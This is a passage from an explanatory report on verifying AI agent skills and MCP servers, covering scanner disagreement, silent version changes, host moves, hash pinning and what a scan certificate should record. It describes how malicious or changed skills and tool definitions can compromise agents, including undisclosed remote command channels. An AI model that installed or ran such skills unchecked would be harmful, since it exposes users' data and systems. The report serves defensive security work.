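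A listing in a vendor's directory certifies even less than a scan does. Anthropic's *GoPlus AgentGuard* (2026), the directory entry for a tool that scans skills, includes a notice that Anthropic does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify how those tools will work.

The Agent Skills standard does not require a scan. Its *Specification* requires only a name and a description, and has no field for a hash, signature or scan result. Skill authors can add any other information, including a claim that a skill passed a scan, but the standard's validation program checks only the format of the header in SKILL.md.

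Anthropic handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, on 22 October 2026. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) proposes a roadmap with versioned releases and security guidance for people who write or install skills. The foundation's announcement, Jones's *Agent Skills*, covers governance and adoption. Neither document announces a requirement to scan, sign or verify skills, so a skill can meet the standard without anyone checking it.

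OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published version 1.0 of its Agentic Skills Top 10 on 17 August, according to *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*. Version 0.5 lists "Poor Scanning" and "Update Drift" among the ten risks. For update drift, OWASP recommends fixing each skill to one version and checking its hash. It also warns that no single control is enough and recommends combining scans with signatures, limited permissions and isolation.

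### Changes under an unchanged name

A registry that stores a scan result under an artifact's name may keep showing that result after the content has changed. In a September 2026 census of MCP servers, Kraishan measured how often this could happen. Of the 21,643 servers in the public registry, 8,900 (41%) had published more than one version. Kraishan compared these servers' descriptions, software packages and web addresses from one version to the next.

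| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in these details | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Silent change | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Web address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A change counts as silent if the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Many silent changes were probably trivial, since the description was rewritten for about 90% of the servers with such a change, perhaps only to correct a mistake.

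The 370 servers that moved to another host are a more serious concern. A user who had already installed one would see the same name, but their requests would go to a different computer and the protocol would not notify them. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The census also misses changes to a server's tool definitions, which describe to a model what each tool does. None of the registry's 72,606 version records includes these definitions, so a publisher could rewrite them without leaving any trace in the registry.

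Among the servers whose listings changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. If the registry had scanned every server once, when it first appeared, then within about a day at least 2,270 results, or one in ten, would have described a server whose listing had since changed. By the August snapshot, the share would have been 21%.

Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a High-severity finding. That comparison does not adjust for the amount of code, which also raises the number of findings. Even so, it suggests that the servers whose results go out of date are often those that most need another scan.

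Repeat scans can be quick. Alfred and Bob report that SkillSpector takes about 3.5 seconds per skill without its language-model stage. At that speed, a single process could scan all 67,453 skills in ClawHub's public dataset in under three days, though people would need much longer to review new findings.

Users can compare file hashes to tell when they need a new scan. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, recorded hashes for 60 skills, plugins and server packages and checked the installed files against them every day. The hash check handled all ten test cases correctly, including one line added to a skill's instructions and an edit that kept the file's size and original timestamp. Their existing scan of configuration files missed the added line, but it covered few of the files, so this is weak evidence about other scanners. Their firm now waits 14 days before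 trusting a changed skill, unless someone records a reason for an exception.

A hash can't cover code that a user never receives. More than a third of the version records in the MCP registry give the address of a server on somebody else's computer. The operator can change the server's code without publishing a new version, and a scan of the public source code doesn't prove that the server runs that code. The "Yahoo Finance" skill had a similar gap. A hash of its folder would have covered the instructions but not the program they told users to download.

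Kraishan recommends that registries keep a history of tool definitions and that users be required to consent again when a server moves to another host. In the meantime, users' software can record the host and package hashes at installation and warn them if either changes.

### What a certificate would have to record

A useful certificate needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the scan and understand the verdict:

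| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A hash of each file, and the address of anything the artifact downloads | Users can check whether the result applies to their copy |
| Scanners | Name, version, rules or model, and settings | Cisco's scanner caught 36% of malicious skills in one test, but 93% with its language-model stage on |
| Date | When each scanner ran | An old pass may predate knowledge of an attack |
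| Scope | Files read, files left out and risks checked | A pass on SKILL.md gives no information about scripts |
| Decision rule | The score or number of alerts that counts as a flag | Identical findings can lead to opposite verdicts |
| Results | Flag, pass or unknown for each scanner | A failed scan should not look like a pass |
| Conflicts | Disagreements that remain open, and the reasons for accepting any finding | Users can judge the decision for themselves |

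OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, a proposed description file for skills, covers part of this list. It includes a hash, a signature, a scanner's name and version, a date and a result. The sample file has room for only one scanner's result, so it could not record disagreement between scanners. It also has no place for the decision rule or the files the scanner skipped. The scan result is optional, and if authors fill it in themselves, their signature shows only that they claimed that result.

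The "unknown" category matters even when most scans succeed. In ClawHub's public dataset, VirusTotal's result was out of date for 233 skills and missing for another 1,580. Koc and colleagues count such results as no flag, which works for measuring overlap. But if a badge used the same rule, all 1,813 skills would pass on scans that were outdated or never finished, and an attacker could get a skill passed by making the scanner crash.

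Xiong and Zhang handled missing evidence more carefully when they searched skills for signs of privileged actions, such as running commands or reading credentials. If they could not read a skill's main file properly, they recorded every such action as unknown instead of absent. They did this for 851 of the 65,175 skills.

The Roku skill from ClawHub's dataset shows what a record of split verdicts would look like. "Unknown" marks details missing from the published account of the case.

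| Field | Entry for gumadeiras/roku |
|---|---|
| Version | Latest public version on 31 May 2026; number unknown |
| File hashes | Unknown |
| VirusTotal | Pass; scan date and engine versions unknown |
| Static analysis | Pass; scan date and version unknown |
| SkillSpector | Flag; scan date, version and settings unknown |
| Scope | Known malware and file reputation (VirusTotal); risky patterns in code and text (static analysis); instructions and declared capabilities (SkillSpector) |
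| Not tested | What happens when an agent runs the skill |
| Decision rule | A status of suspicious or malicious counts as a flag |
| Registry's verdict | Suspicious: review before trusting |
| Reason | The skill accepts commands through Telegram and a local channel, and does not properly disclose this |
| Still open | Who can send those commands, and whether the owner can turn the channels off |

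This record supports the claim that VirusTotal and static analysis raised no flag on a version of the skill. It has no hash, so it can't prove that a user's copy is that version. Koc and colleagues want future releases of the dataset to preserve file revisions, scan times, and scanner, model and policy versions, which would fill most of the gaps.

The two passes do not refute SkillSpector's finding, because neither scanner checks whether a skill discloses its control channels. To settle the open question, someone would have to read the code that handles incoming commands or send a command from an unauthorised account. Another malware scan would not settle it.

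### One badge or separate findings

People have to decide whether to install a skill, and most can't investigate a record like the one above. Users have installed skills nearly 280 million times, according to Anthropic. Novaknown reports that Anthropic advises businesses to review every file in a skill and to have someone other than the author do it. Many small companies have nobody with the time or training for that, and a single badge spares them the work.

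People who install a skill can't count on other users to have reviewed it. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment, while 85% of the readable skills contained signs of privileged actions. Some people may review a skill without leaving a comment, so the lack of feedback only suggests that reviews are rare. Koc and colleagues note that earlier research found developers routinely ignore or suppress security warnings, so more detailed scan results may not help either. A clear "blocked" result may protect these users better than a page of findings.

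Choosing a rule that blocks the right skills is difficult. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran SkillSpector without its language-model stage on the skills at Workloft. The scanner recommended against installing 15 of the 53, almost all of them official plugins from the vendors whose tools the firm used. Blocking those 15 automatically would have removed more than a quarter of the collection. In a later test at the same firm, a rule that blocked any High or Critical finding stopped nine of ten malicious skills that Alfred and Bob had written, but it would also have blocked some of the firm's own harmless tools.

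A single badge also applies one risk tolerance to every user. One ClawHub skill connects an agent to the user's health data and handles the login tokens for it. SkillSpector gave the skill a risk score of 100 out of 100, while the registry rated it clean because it does what its description says. A person tracking their own fitness might accept access that a hospital might refuse. Both need to know what the skill can reach, and neither the score nor the verdict includes that information.

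The Roku skill's result depends on the hidden rule. A majority vote would pass it, since two of three scanners raised no flag, and users would not learn about the undisclosed channels. An "any flag" rule would block it, although it is a genuine remote control from a known developer.

A registry can offer a decision without hiding the evidence. It can block artifacts when there is strong evidence of malice, such as a file that analysts have identified as a password stealer. For the rest, it can show a recommendation with the main reason and link to the full record. For the Roku skill, the recommendation could read, "Review before installing. Accepts outside commands that its description does not properly disclose. VirusTotal found no malware." When no scanner raises a flag, the registry can report "No flags from three scanners on 31 May 2026", but it doesn't have the evidence to label the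 artifact "Safe".

Separate findings are worth the extra reading only if they lead to better choices. Researchers could test this using skills whose true status is known, showing one group of users a badge and another group the findings, then comparing what each group installs.
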